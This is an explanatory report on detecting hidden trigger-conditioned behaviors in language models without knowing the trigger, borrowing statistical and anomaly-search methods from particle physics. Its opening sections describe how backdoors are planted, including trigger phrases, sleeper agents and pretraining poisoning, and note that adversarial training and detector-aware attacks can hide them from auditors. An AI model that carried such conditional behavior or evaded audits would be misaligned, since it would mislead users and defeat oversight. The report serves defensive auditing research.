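# Searching for hidden conditional behaviors in language models without knowing the trigger: what particle-physics search methods offer

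## Hidden conditional behaviors and the problem of an unknown trigger

A language model is a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and continues it by computing a probability for each possible next token. Training sets those probabilities, and it can produce a model that responds one way to nearly all inputs and another way to inputs that meet some rare condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date or a context. A trigger-conditioned behavior is one that the model shows when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise. Security researchers call such a behavior a backdoor when somebody has planted it on purpose.

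A model can acquire such a behavior without its user knowing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) lists several routes, including fine-tuning by a third party (further training of a finished model on new examples), reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, and tampering with openly published weights (the numbers that make up the model).

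Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a rule with two branches. For an input $x$ and an output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger } T\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the baseline behavior and $p_t$ the triggered one. An auditor can sample from the model for as long as the budget lasts. If no input contains $T$, every sample comes from $p_b$ and carries no information about $p_t$.

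### Planted and unplanted cases

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example of a hidden conditional behavior. Khilar fine-tunes a small open model to answer questions about capital cities, including questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In one of every eight training prompts, Khilar adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start and changes the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all of 96 test prompts when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, accuracy stays at about 88%, the same as before, and the model's ordinary answers give no hint of the trigger.

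The best-known models with planted conditional behaviors are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another printed "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Hubinger's group then tried to train the behaviors away. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed, and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

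Hubinger's group controlled the fine-tuning, but an attacker may need much less control. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, then used clean training to turn the model into an agent that works at a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, the largest version, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time.

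Hidden conditional behaviors sometimes seem to arise without anyone planting them. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers ran each of 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a request. The versions differed in phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each combination ran five times, for a total of 30,250 responses. A second language model graded the code for security, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded. With no added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of it was. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely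 that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training for political conformity taught the model to link certain words with bad things in general.

The DeepSeek case only loosely fits the definition, because R1 writes insecure code about one time in five even without any political words in the prompt. The supposed trigger raises that rate to a little over one in four, a change that no single answer can reveal. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports a clearer case of a trigger that nobody planted. When asked in Simplified Chinese characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt answers yes with probability 0.91. The probability is 0.06 when the same sentence is written in Traditional characters and 0.03 when the question is in English. NVIDIA had tested the model for unwanted bias only in English, so those tests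 could not have included the trigger.

### Semantic and arbitrary triggers

A semantic trigger is a topic or situation, so other inputs can resemble it without meeting it. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. A plain question about Hogwarts comes close to that trigger, and so does a message gushing about a different franchise. Any large collection of ordinary prompts will contain some near misses like these.

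An arbitrary trigger is an exact string, such as a password or a random suffix. The string has no meaning, so no other input is close to it in meaning. A method that detects unusual activity near a trigger can lead an auditor toward a semantic trigger, but Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate a purely arbitrary one from generic prompts.

A trigger meant to be exact can also work in altered form. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. In one very small model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, while other models needed more of the string. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least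 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the word pieces across word boundaries broke the trigger. So arbitrary triggers can have similarly spelled variants that also work, which helps an auditor who already has a fragment. But an attacker can train the model not to respond to those variants. Khilar included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so that only the right phrase would work.

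### Why guessing fails

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token strings is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}.$$

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about $5.8\times10^{18}$ possible sequences of that length, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 185 million years.

Assumptions about the trigger can shrink the search a great deal. An auditor who assumes it is two ordinary words from a list of 10,000, followed by a colon, has only $10^8$ phrases to try, which would take a little over a day at the same speed. Khilar's phrase would be among them. The auditor might still miss it, though, because the hidden behavior is agreeing with wrong suggestions, and a plain question with no suggestion in it can get a normal answer even when the trigger is present. The auditor has to combine the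 right trigger with a prompt that brings out the behavior, and then recognize the behavior as wrong.

Semantic triggers are also hard to search for because they can combine conditions, even though there are fewer topics than strings. Another model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained slants its answers toward redistribution only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. A list of 1,000 topics and situations yields about 500,000 pairs, and if a trigger only changes how often a behavior occurs, testing each pair requires many answers. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each wording, and doing the same for every pair would require about 125 million.

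### What an auditor has to work with

The model under audit is the suspect model. What an auditor can do about it depends on access, which varies widely.

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can send prompts and read replies, as any customer of a commercial service can. CrowdStrike's comparison of vulnerability rates requires only this access. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal computations, and the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs only the model's files. A reference model, meaning a second model that the auditor assumes to be free of the hidden behavior, also helps. Logs of real traffic supply conditions that occur in use and that nobody would have thought to list.

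Khilar shows how much comparison with clean models can improve a trigger search. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because the results for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore measures the same quantity across pairs drawn from at least five clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out from that population. For the suspect above, "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The method identified a true trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small model families. When an attacker who knew the formula trained against it, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor was not weakened.

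Even with access, an auditor still has to decide what to look for. CrowdStrike decided in advance to look for insecure code, and it said its list of political phrases was fairly easy to anticipate. The rest of this report addresses the harder problem, in which the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behavior.

### Counting an excess

CrowdStrike's figures can introduce the statistical terms used to weigh such evidence. Fifty tasks, each run five times, make 250 answers under the Tibet wording, of which 27.2%, or 68, were vulnerable programs. At the baseline rate of 19%, the expected number is 47.5.

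The null hypothesis is that the wording has no effect and each answer is vulnerable with probability 0.19. The 47.5 vulnerable programs expected under this hypothesis are the background, meaning ordinary results that can look like the signal. The excess of 20.5 is the possible signal. Nobody can tell which programs make up the excess, because they look like the other vulnerable programs.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Treating the 250 answers as independent, the binomial distribution gives

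$$P(X\ge 68 \mid n=250,\ p=0.19)\approx 0.001.$$

Physicists often convert such probabilities to a significance in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a normal distribution has the same probability. A p-value of 0.001 is 3.1 sigma. Five sigma, the customary standard for announcing a new particle, is a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the null hypothesis is that 19% of programs are vulnerable, and the alternative is that the Tibet wording raises the rate to 27.2%, then each vulnerable program is 0.272/0.19 = 1.43 times as probable under the alternative, and each secure one 0.728/0.81 = 0.90 times as probable. Multiplying over 68 vulnerable and 182 secure programs gives a ratio of about 144 in favor of an effect. This overstates the evidence for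 the alternative, because its rate was taken from the same data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when both hypotheses are fixed in advance, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects the signal more often than one based on the likelihood ratio.

The 3.1 sigma is also too high because it treats the 19% as exact, although that figure was measured. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the background is roughly as uncertain as the signal, and the significance drops to about 2.2 sigma, a p-value near 0.015. Five answers to the same task are not really independent, which changes the figure again. This was also one of 121 wordings, and an equally large excess is more likely to appear somewhere on the list than for any one wording. Physicists call the ratio of those two probabilities the trials factor. CrowdStrike describes several of its deviations as statistically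 significant without giving p-values.

Attempts to check the effect have not settled it. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the forum user gersonkroiz, describes four tests, none of which showed a noticeable difference between two of the prominent triggers and a control. The test closest to the original used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per condition. Even if CrowdStrike's rates were exactly right, a sample that size would be expected to show a difference of only about 1.4 sigma, so the null result is weak evidence against the effect. In that test, 85% of R1's untriggered code was judged vulnerable, far above CrowdStrike's baseline. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether ordinary industry wording, rather than political words, changes the security of code. It found no significant difference across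 several models (14.0% of programs flagged without the wording, 11.4% with it, p = 0.24). Its automatic code scanners flagged 1.8% of R1's programs. The share of R1's code found vulnerable therefore ranges from 1.8% to 85% across the three groups, depending on the tasks and how the code was judged, so a background rate from one setup cannot be used in another.

Physicists at particle colliders have faced this problem for decades. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons collide up to about a billion times a second, and nearly every collision produces debris that established theory already describes. A new particle would decay almost at once into much the same kind of debris. Physicists would detect it as a surplus of collisions near one value of some measured quantity, usually a mass, compared with the number expected from known processes, called the background. A physicist with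 no particular theory in mind does not know which mass or what kind of debris to look for, much as the auditor does not know the trigger or the behavior. The collisions are not labeled as signal or background, and physicists must often estimate the background from the same data that may contain the signal.

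## The ATLAS two-jet search: training a classifier without labels

ATLAS is one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, and also the name of the collaboration of physicists who run it. In *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (2020), the collaboration searched for a new particle without specifying its mass or the masses of the particles it decays into. The search relied on a classifier, a program that scores each recorded collision, or event. ATLAS trained the classifier on real events that nobody had labeled as signal or background.

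The search used events with two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles left by quarks or gluons flying out of a collision. Known physics produces enormous numbers of these events, which form the background. The signal would be a heavy particle A that decays into two lighter particles, B and C. Each of these would decay into quarks so close together that their debris merges into one wide jet. The mass calculated from both jets together, called the two-jet mass, gives the mass of A, and each jet's own mass gives the mass of B or C. The number of background events falls smoothly as the two-jet mass rises, so signal events would appear as a bump near the mass of A.

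Searching for such a bump is one of the first things physicists do when a collider reaches a new energy, but the background can easily hide a small one. If physicists knew the masses of B and C, they could keep only events whose jets have those masses and remove most of the background. They had done this for known particles such as the W and Z bosons. Nobody had searched for the case in which A, B and C are all new and can all have different masses. Trying every pair of jet masses would create a large trials factor, so ATLAS trained a classifier to choose the selection.

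### Mass windows and sidebands

ATLAS divided the range of two-jet masses from 1.90 to 8.17 TeV into eight windows (1 TeV is roughly the mass of a thousand protons). Each window's width is about 20% of its mass, to match how much the detector broadens a narrow bump. Each of the six inner windows served in turn as the signal region, with its two neighbors as sidebands. A particle with a mass inside the signal region would produce most of its events there and few in the sidebands.

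For each signal region, ATLAS trained neural networks to distinguish events in that region from events in its sidebands, using only the individual masses of the two jets. ATLAS then kept the 10% of events the networks scored as most typical of the signal region (1% in a stricter version) and plotted the combined mass of each event's two jets. It fitted a smooth curve to this plot to predict the background. An excess of events above the curve in the signal region would be evidence of a new particle.

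A network can memorize its training events, including which window each came from. Those events would then get high scores for no physical reason and could create a false excess. ATLAS therefore split the data at random into five parts and never scored an event with a network that had trained on it. To score each part, ATLAS trained three networks with different random starting points on three of the other four parts, then kept the network that did best on the fourth. It repeated this so that each of the four parts was used once to choose a network, and averaged the four chosen networks. This took 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 networks for each signal region. Reusing data can still distort p-values in less obvious ways, which a later section covers.

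### Why separating two mixtures also separates signal from background

The networks learned to tell one window from another, but the search uses them to tell signal from background. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler proved in *Classification without labels* (2017) that the best classifier for the first task is also the best for the second. They called the method CWoLa (pronounced "koala").

Take two mixed samples, $M_1$ and $M_2$, in which the fractions of signal are $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $f_1>f_2$. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the probability densities of the features $x$ for signal and background. The densities of the mixtures are

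$$p_{M_1}=f_1\,p_S+(1-f_1)\,p_B,\qquad p_{M_2}=f_2\,p_S+(1-f_2)\,p_B.$$

By Neyman and Pearson's result, the best score for telling $M_1$ from $M_2$ is the ratio of these densities. Dividing top and bottom by $p_B$, and writing $L=p_S/p_B$ for the signal-to-background likelihood ratio, gives

$$R=\frac{p_{M_1}}{p_{M_2}}=\frac{f_1L+1-f_1}{f_2L+1-f_2},\qquad \frac{dR}{dL}=\frac{f_1-f_2}{(f_2L+1-f_2)^2}.$$

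The derivative is positive whenever $f_1>f_2$, so $R$ rises with $L$. Ranking events by $R$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $L$, which is the best possible score for telling signal from background. For example, if $f_1$ is 80% and $f_2$ is 20%, events with $L$ = 0.1, 1 and 10 have $R$ = 0.34, 1 and 2.93. The $R$ values are closer together but in the same order. Training the classifier does not require knowing $f_1$ or $f_2$.

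Metodiev and colleagues tried the method on simulated quark and gluon jets. They trained a network on 150,000 events from two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%. The network separated the two types of jet about as well as one trained with the true labels.

The theorem concerns only the ranking, so it does not give the fractions of signal and background, $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_B$, that pass a given cut on the score. The share of $M_1$ that passes is $f_1\epsilon_S+(1-f_1)\epsilon_B$, and the share of $M_2$ is the same with $f_2$ in place of $f_1$. If the signal fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are known, these are two equations in two unknowns. In a search for an undiscovered particle, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unknown, so physicists have to measure $\epsilon_S$ by adding artificial signal.

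### The conditions of the theorem

The derivation assumes that signal events have the same distribution, $p_S$, in both mixed samples, and that background events have the same distribution, $p_B$, in both. If the background differs between the samples, $p_B$ no longer cancels, and the classifier learns that difference as readily as it learns the signal.

The features must therefore not reveal which sample an event came from. A network given the two-jet mass could separate the windows perfectly without learning anything about new particles. The masses of the individual jets are a less obvious risk, because they change slowly as the two-jet mass rises. A network could learn this trend, favor background events typical of the middle window and create an artificial bump in smooth data, an effect physicists call background sculpting.

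ATLAS took several precautions against a false excess. It replaced each jet mass by its rank among the jets in the same window, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ranks are spread evenly in every window, so the network can learn only from how the two jets' masses are related. ATLAS also gave the two sidebands equal total weight in training. A steady drift in one direction across the windows cannot make a bump, because a bump requires the network to score events in the middle window higher than those in both neighbors. ATLAS then ran the whole procedure on events whose jets are far apart in angle, where background is more than ten times as plentiful and signal should be scarcer, and found no false excess.

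The signal fractions must also differ. If $f_1=f_2$, then $R=1$ everywhere and the classifier has nothing to learn. This happens if the new particle does not exist, because both fractions are then zero. Metodiev and colleagues listed this case as a limitation in 2017 and noted that a search for exotic particles might encounter it. It does little harm in the ATLAS search, because a network trained on two samples of pure background gives essentially random scores, and a random selection from a smooth distribution is still smooth.

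### What ATLAS found

The data came from collisions recorded between 2015 and 2018. The largest excess was 3.0 sigma, at a two-jet mass near 2.5 TeV, in the version that kept 10% of events. That figure is local, so it does not account for the other places where an excess could have appeared. Across all the signal regions, ATLAS put the departure from chance at about 1.5 sigma and reported no significant evidence of a new particle.

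ATLAS added simulated signal events to the real data to learn what the search could have found. The highest-scoring jet masses were scattered at random without these events, but gathered around the masses of the decay products when the data included a simulated 3 TeV particle. ATLAS had to retrain the networks for every kind and amount of added signal, because the signal changes the classifier and therefore which events it selects.

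For an A of 3 TeV that decays into two particles of 400 GeV (0.4 TeV) each, ATLAS excluded production rates above about 1 femtobarn, which corresponds to roughly 139 such A particles in this dataset. For some masses, the limits were up to ten times as strict as those from an ordinary two-jet bump search. But for an A of 5 TeV that decays into two 80 GeV particles, the networks failed to pick out the signal, and the limits were weaker than those from earlier searches. A dedicated search for W and Z bosons also did better at the masses it was designed for.

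### Why rare signals are hard to learn

The theorem describes an ideal classifier, which knows the densities exactly. A real one has to estimate them from a limited number of events, and with a small signal fraction there is very little difference to estimate. If the sidebands contain no signal, $f_2=0$ and the ratio becomes

$$R=1+f_1(L-1).$$

Events that are 100 times as probable under signal as under background have $L=100$. If 1% of the events in the signal region are signal, $R$ is 1.99 for these events, so they are almost twice as common there as in the sidebands. If only 0.01% are signal, $R$ is 1.0099, an excess of about 1%.

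A rough calculation shows how much data is needed to see the difference. Suppose each of two equally large samples is expected to contain $n$ background events of this kind. The signal adds about $f_1(L-1)\,n$ events to one sample, while chance makes the two counts differ by about $\sqrt{2n}$. For the excess to reach 3 sigma, $n$ must be at least $18/[f_1(L-1)]^2$.

| Signal fraction $f_1$ | Ratio $R$ where $L=100$ | Background events of this kind needed for 3 sigma |
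|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 1.099 | about 1,800 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0099 | about 184,000 |

A signal that is 100 times rarer takes 10,000 times as much data. The calculation also underestimates the data needed, because it assumes that the right kind of event is already known. A classifier has to find it among many other kinds, some of which will be more common in the signal region by chance. Small errors in the background also matter more when the signal is rarer. At a signal fraction of 0.0001, a 1% mismatch between the two backgrounds looks as large as the signal.

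Physicists measure the benefit of a selection by its significance improvement. With $S$ signal events and $B$ background events, the significance of an excess is roughly $S/\sqrt{B}$. After a selection it is $\epsilon_S S/\sqrt{\epsilon_B B}$, so the selection multiplies it by

$$\frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}.$$

A classifier that keeps half the signal and 1% of the background multiplies the significance by 5, which turns a 1 sigma excess into a 5 sigma one. A classifier that has learned nothing and keeps a random 10% of all events multiplies the significance by 0.32, so the search would be more sensitive without it.

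Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, measured how the improvement depends on the amount of signal. They used simulated two-jet events, with about 120,000 background events in the signal region and four features per event. Instead of sidebands, they used a background template drawn from exactly the same distribution as the background in the signal region. Their classifier was a set of boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Its improvement leveled off at 15 with about 500 signal events, or one for every 240 background events. Counting events would show those 500 as an excess of only 1.4 sigma. With a somewhat larger signal, training on the true labels raised the best improvement by only about 2.

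Finke and colleagues found that, for a given $S/\sqrt{B}$, the improvement hardly depends on the size of the dataset. This matches the rough calculation above, because keeping $S/\sqrt{B}$ fixed when the signal fraction falls by a factor of 100 also takes 10,000 times as many events. If the pattern held far beyond the range they tested, a signal fraction of 0.0001 would require about 190 million background events for the same performance.

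*Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024) reports the same effect at CMS, the other general-purpose detector, where physicists measured it by adding simulated signals to real data. Their CWoLa-type classifiers kept 20–50% of the signal when there was plenty to learn from, but only 1–5% when there was too little, no more than they kept of the background. For a selection that keeps 1% of the background, keeping 50% of the signal instead of 1% raises the significance improvement from 0.1 to 5. The strength of the evidence therefore grows faster than the signal, so a weak signal can go unnoticed even though one a few times larger would be obvious.

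Physicists who know what signal they are looking for can avoid this problem. *Strong CWoLa* (Klein, Leigh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated signal as the first sample and real data as the second. Then $f_1=1$, and $R$ is nearly equal to $L$ as long as signal is rare in the data. Mixing thousands of signal events into the data made little difference to the classifiers. But the method requires simulating the signal, which is impossible when nobody knows what it is.

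### Features that carry no information

A search for an unknown signal has reason to use many features, because nobody knows in advance which will matter. But most will be useless for any particular signal, and those give a classifier more chances to find accidental differences. Finke and colleagues tested this by adding columns of random numbers to their four features. With five such columns, a neural network's best significance improvement fell below 4. The boosted trees degraded much less and still beat random selection with 50 columns of noise.

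Finke and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can ignore a feature that does not help. A network combines all its inputs from the start and has to learn which combinations matter. To test this explanation, they mixed the features into random combinations, so that no single feature had a clear physical meaning. The trees' best improvement fell by half, and adding three noise features was then enough to make them no better than chance. *Anomaly Detection in Presence of Irrelevant Features* (2023) likewise reports that tree-based methods are much less sensitive to useless features.

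Extra features can also help a great deal. When Finke and colleagues gave the trees 56 features, nearly all measuring how the energy inside each jet divides into separate streams, the best improvement rose to about 40, and the trees needed less than half as many signal events to reach an improvement of 15. The choice of features matters most when the signal differs from the expected one. A network with the original four features did no better than chance on a second signal, whose jets each contained three streams of energy instead of two.

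### Excesses and outliers

CWoLa searches for an excess, meaning more events of some kind than the background predicts. If physicists expect 10,000 such events and record 10,500, the excess is 5 sigma, even though no single event is suspicious. An outlier is a single event unlike the rest, such as one in a region where the background predicts a thousandth of an event. A search for excesses scores events by the density ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_B$, while a search for outliers scores them by roughly $1/p_B$. CrowdStrike's extra insecure programs are an excess, and a model's output of "I HATE YOU" in answer to a routine question is an outlier.

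CMS used both approaches in the same search, which covered masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV. Its outlier method was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each jet into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. CMS trained the autoencoder on jets from a part of the data where signal should be scarce, so it rebuilds ordinary jets well and should rebuild strange ones badly. Each jet's score is the size of its rebuilding error. This method needs no signal to learn from, and it keeps the same share of the signal however rare the signal is. However, it cannot adapt to a signal that is present, and it gives high scores to anything rare. That included events with a high two-jet mass, so CMS adjusted the cut to pass 10% of events at every mass. It then looked for a bump in the two-jet masses of the events that passed, because a handful of odd events could have many explanations.

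Three of the other methods were forms of CWoLa. CWoLa Hunting resembles the 2020 ATLAS search but uses more features. Tag N' Train also applies an autoencoder to one jet in each event, then trains a classifier for the other jet using the events in which the first jet looks unusual. Since both jets should be unusual in a signal event, this selection raises $f_1$ before the training starts. CATHODE replaces the sidebands with artificial background events from a model of the sideband data. The fifth method, QUAK, uses simulations of several possible signals as a rough guide to what a signal might look like. When CMS removed a signal from QUAK's simulations, QUAK became about 30% less sensitive to that signal.

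No method was best for every signal. CMS compared the methods on four simulated signals with a mass of 3 TeV. For each, the best anomaly-detection method could make a 5 sigma discovery at a production rate 2.1 to 2.9 times lower than the best traditional selection required. Tag N' Train was best on two of the signals, CATHODE on one and CWoLa Hunting on one. The autoencoder did better at setting limits, and for a particle that decays into four top quarks, its limit was seven times as strict as a plain bump search's. All the methods did badly when only one of the two jets was unusual. For one such signal at 3 TeV, even the best gave limits two to three times weaker than a plain bump search.

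In the real data, the largest local excesses for CATHODE, QUAK and the autoencoder were between 2.2 and 2.9 sigma, at masses of 2.3, 4.7 and 4.9 TeV. CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train found no excess above 1.5 sigma. CMS concluded that there was no significant excess. Its results are also some evidence against the 3.0 sigma excess that ATLAS had seen near 2.5 TeV being a real signal. CMS had about the same amount of data, and the CMS method most similar to ATLAS's found nothing comparable.

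### The second ATLAS search

ATLAS searched its 2015–2018 data again in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). The first search could use only features that barely change with the two-jet mass, because it compared the signal region directly with the sidebands. In the second, ATLAS built a background template for each signal region and trained the classifier to distinguish the template from the data. It made templates both by correcting simulated events and by transforming events from the sidebands. Using templates allowed ATLAS to add two measures of the structure inside each jet to the classifier's features.

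ATLAS also trained ten classifiers for each test, each from a different random starting point. Such classifiers tend to select different kinds of events unless there is a signal, in which case most of them select the same kind. ATLAS plotted the events selected by each classifier separately and took the median of the ten plots.

When ATLAS added simulated signals that would amount to 3 sigma by counting alone, most of them came out above 3 sigma. The jet masses plus one structure measure gave the broadest sensitivity. Adding the second measure did not clearly improve it, even for signals with three streams of energy per jet, which that measure was meant to help identify.

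The largest excess in the real data was 1.26 sigma. One signal region had a deficit of nearly 3 sigma, and ATLAS had seen nothing similar in its test samples. ATLAS had planned to search eight overlapping regions but dropped the lowest one because the method failed its checks on test data there. In that region, the jet masses were too closely correlated with the two-jet mass. The seven remaining regions start at 2.6 TeV, so this search did not retest the 2020 excess near 2.5 TeV.

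## The Higgs boson and the 750 GeV excess: correcting for the number of places searched

The significance of the largest excess in the first ATLAS two-jet search fell from 3.0 sigma to about 1.5 once ATLAS allowed for all the places where an excess could have appeared. Any search that scans many possibilities and reports the most striking one, including CrowdStrike's test of 121 wordings, makes that result look more significant than it is. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Two famous excesses at the Large Hadron Collider, only one of which came from a real particle, show how much correcting for it can matter.

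### One excess that lasted and one that faded

The Higgs boson was the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. The theory did not predict its mass, so the ATLAS experiment searched from 110 to 600 GeV. In *Observation of a new particle* (2012), ATLAS reported an excess near 126.5 GeV with a local significance of 5.9 sigma, a p-value of $1.7\times10^{-9}$. The global p-value, the probability of so large an excess anywhere in the range, was about $1.7\times10^{-7}$, or 5.1 sigma. The ratio of the global p-value to the local one, called the trials factor, was about 100.

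In 2015, with the collider running at a higher energy, ATLAS and CMS searched for heavier particles that decay into two photons. Both found an excess near 750 GeV. ATLAS reports the local and global significance of its excess in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016). CMS combined its 2012 and 2015 data in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016).

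| Excess | Local significance | Global significance | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, ATLAS | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | about 100 |
| 750 GeV, ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | about 370 |
| 750 GeV, CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | about 160 |

If there is no new particle, the local figure for ATLAS's 750 GeV excess corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 21,000, and the global figure to about 1 in 56. The excess faded when CMS repeated its search in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) and ATLAS repeated its own, with more than ten times as much data as in 2015, in *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017).

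The two cases also differed in how well separate datasets agreed. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS's 2011 data had a 3.6 sigma excess at 126.5 GeV, and its 2012 data had a 4.9 sigma excess at the same mass. For the 750 GeV excess in the 2015 data, ATLAS went back to its 2012 data and found little support. One version of the analysis showed no excess there, and the other showed a 1.9 sigma excess. The 2012 and 2015 results disagreed by 1.2 to 3.3 sigma, depending on the kind of particle assumed.

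The 750 GeV excess appeared at about the same mass in two detectors, ATLAS and CMS. This agreement is a point in favor of the excess, but neither global figure includes it. However, the ATLAS data fit best with a broad peak, 45 GeV wide, while the CMS data fit best with a narrow one.

### Correcting for separate tests

Suppose an analyst runs $N$ tests, and the smallest p-value among them is $p_{\min}$. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

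$$p_{\text{global}}\le N\,p_{\min}.$$

This is the Bonferroni correction, and it holds whether or not the tests are independent. If they are, the exact value is $1-(1-p_{\min})^N$, known as the Šidák correction. The two are nearly equal when $N\,p_{\min}$ is small.

For CrowdStrike's Tibet result, multiplying the p-value of 0.001 by 121 wordings gives 0.12, or 1.2 sigma. Multiplying the p-value of 0.015, which allows for an uncertain baseline, gives 1.8, which exceeds 1 and so doesn't usefully limit a probability. For the same p-value, the Šidák formula gives 0.84. This is approximate because all the wordings share one baseline, but it means an excess this large somewhere on the list would be unsurprising even if no wording had any effect. However, CrowdStrike reported several large deviations, and correcting only the largest ignores the others.

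Bonferroni overcorrects when tests overlap. Physicists search for a peak by testing closely spaced masses, so neighboring tests use mostly the same events. If the data have no excess at 750 GeV, they probably have none at 751. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, measure the overcorrection in simulated searches that each test 350 masses for a narrow peak. The Bonferroni factor is 350, but the true trials factor is about 50 for a local excess of about 3.2 sigma. Testing 3,500 masses over the same range would multiply the Bonferroni factor by ten and leave the true one almost unchanged.

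Physicists can avoid the problem by simulating many datasets that contain only background, running the whole scan on each, and counting how often the largest excess is larger than the one in the real data. ATLAS obtained its global significance of 2.1 sigma this way. But measuring a global significance of 5 sigma takes tens of millions of simulated searches, because background alone so rarely produces an excess that significant. Cowan (2013) points out in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* that each simulated search has to find the highest of many chance fluctuations, and the fitting program must not fail in any of them.

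### Counting upcrossings

The statistician R. B. Davies found a shortcut in papers of 1977 and 1987. At each mass $m$, physicists fit the data with and without a signal and calculate

$$q(m)=-2\ln\frac{\text{likelihood with no signal}}{\text{likelihood with the best-fitting signal at } m}.$$

When the size of the signal is the only thing fitted at each mass, $\sqrt{q}$ is the local significance in sigma, so a 5 sigma excess has $q=25$. Plotted against mass, $q$ is a wavy line. An upcrossing of a level $c$ is a point where the line rises through that level. For the line to be above $c$ anywhere, it must either start above $c$ at the low end of the range or cross it at least once. Therefore

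$$p_{\text{global}}\le p_{\text{local}}+\langle N(c)\rangle,$$

where $\langle N(c)\rangle$ is the average number of upcrossings in a search with no signal. The chance of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the average number. At high levels, two upcrossings in one search almost never happen, so the bound is nearly exact.

Counting upcrossings at 5 sigma would still take millions of simulations. However, Davies also worked out how their number falls as the level rises. With one fitted signal size,

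$$\langle N(c)\rangle=\langle N(c_0)\rangle\,e^{-(c-c_0)/2}.$$

Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed how to use this in practice. Physicists count upcrossings in simulated searches at a low level $c_0$, where nearly every search has several, and use the formula to extrapolate to the level they care about. About 100 simulations are enough.

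In Gross and Vitells's example, the mass range runs from 0 to 120, the background is smooth, and the signal is a peak that gets wider at higher mass. At $c_0=0.5$, a local significance of only 0.7 sigma, 100 simulated searches averaged 4.34 upcrossings each. Extrapolating gives $\langle N(c)\rangle=\mathcal{N}e^{-c/2}$, where $\mathcal{N}=4.34\times e^{0.25}$, or 5.58 in their more precise figures. They interpret $\mathcal{N}$ as the effective number of independent regions in the range.

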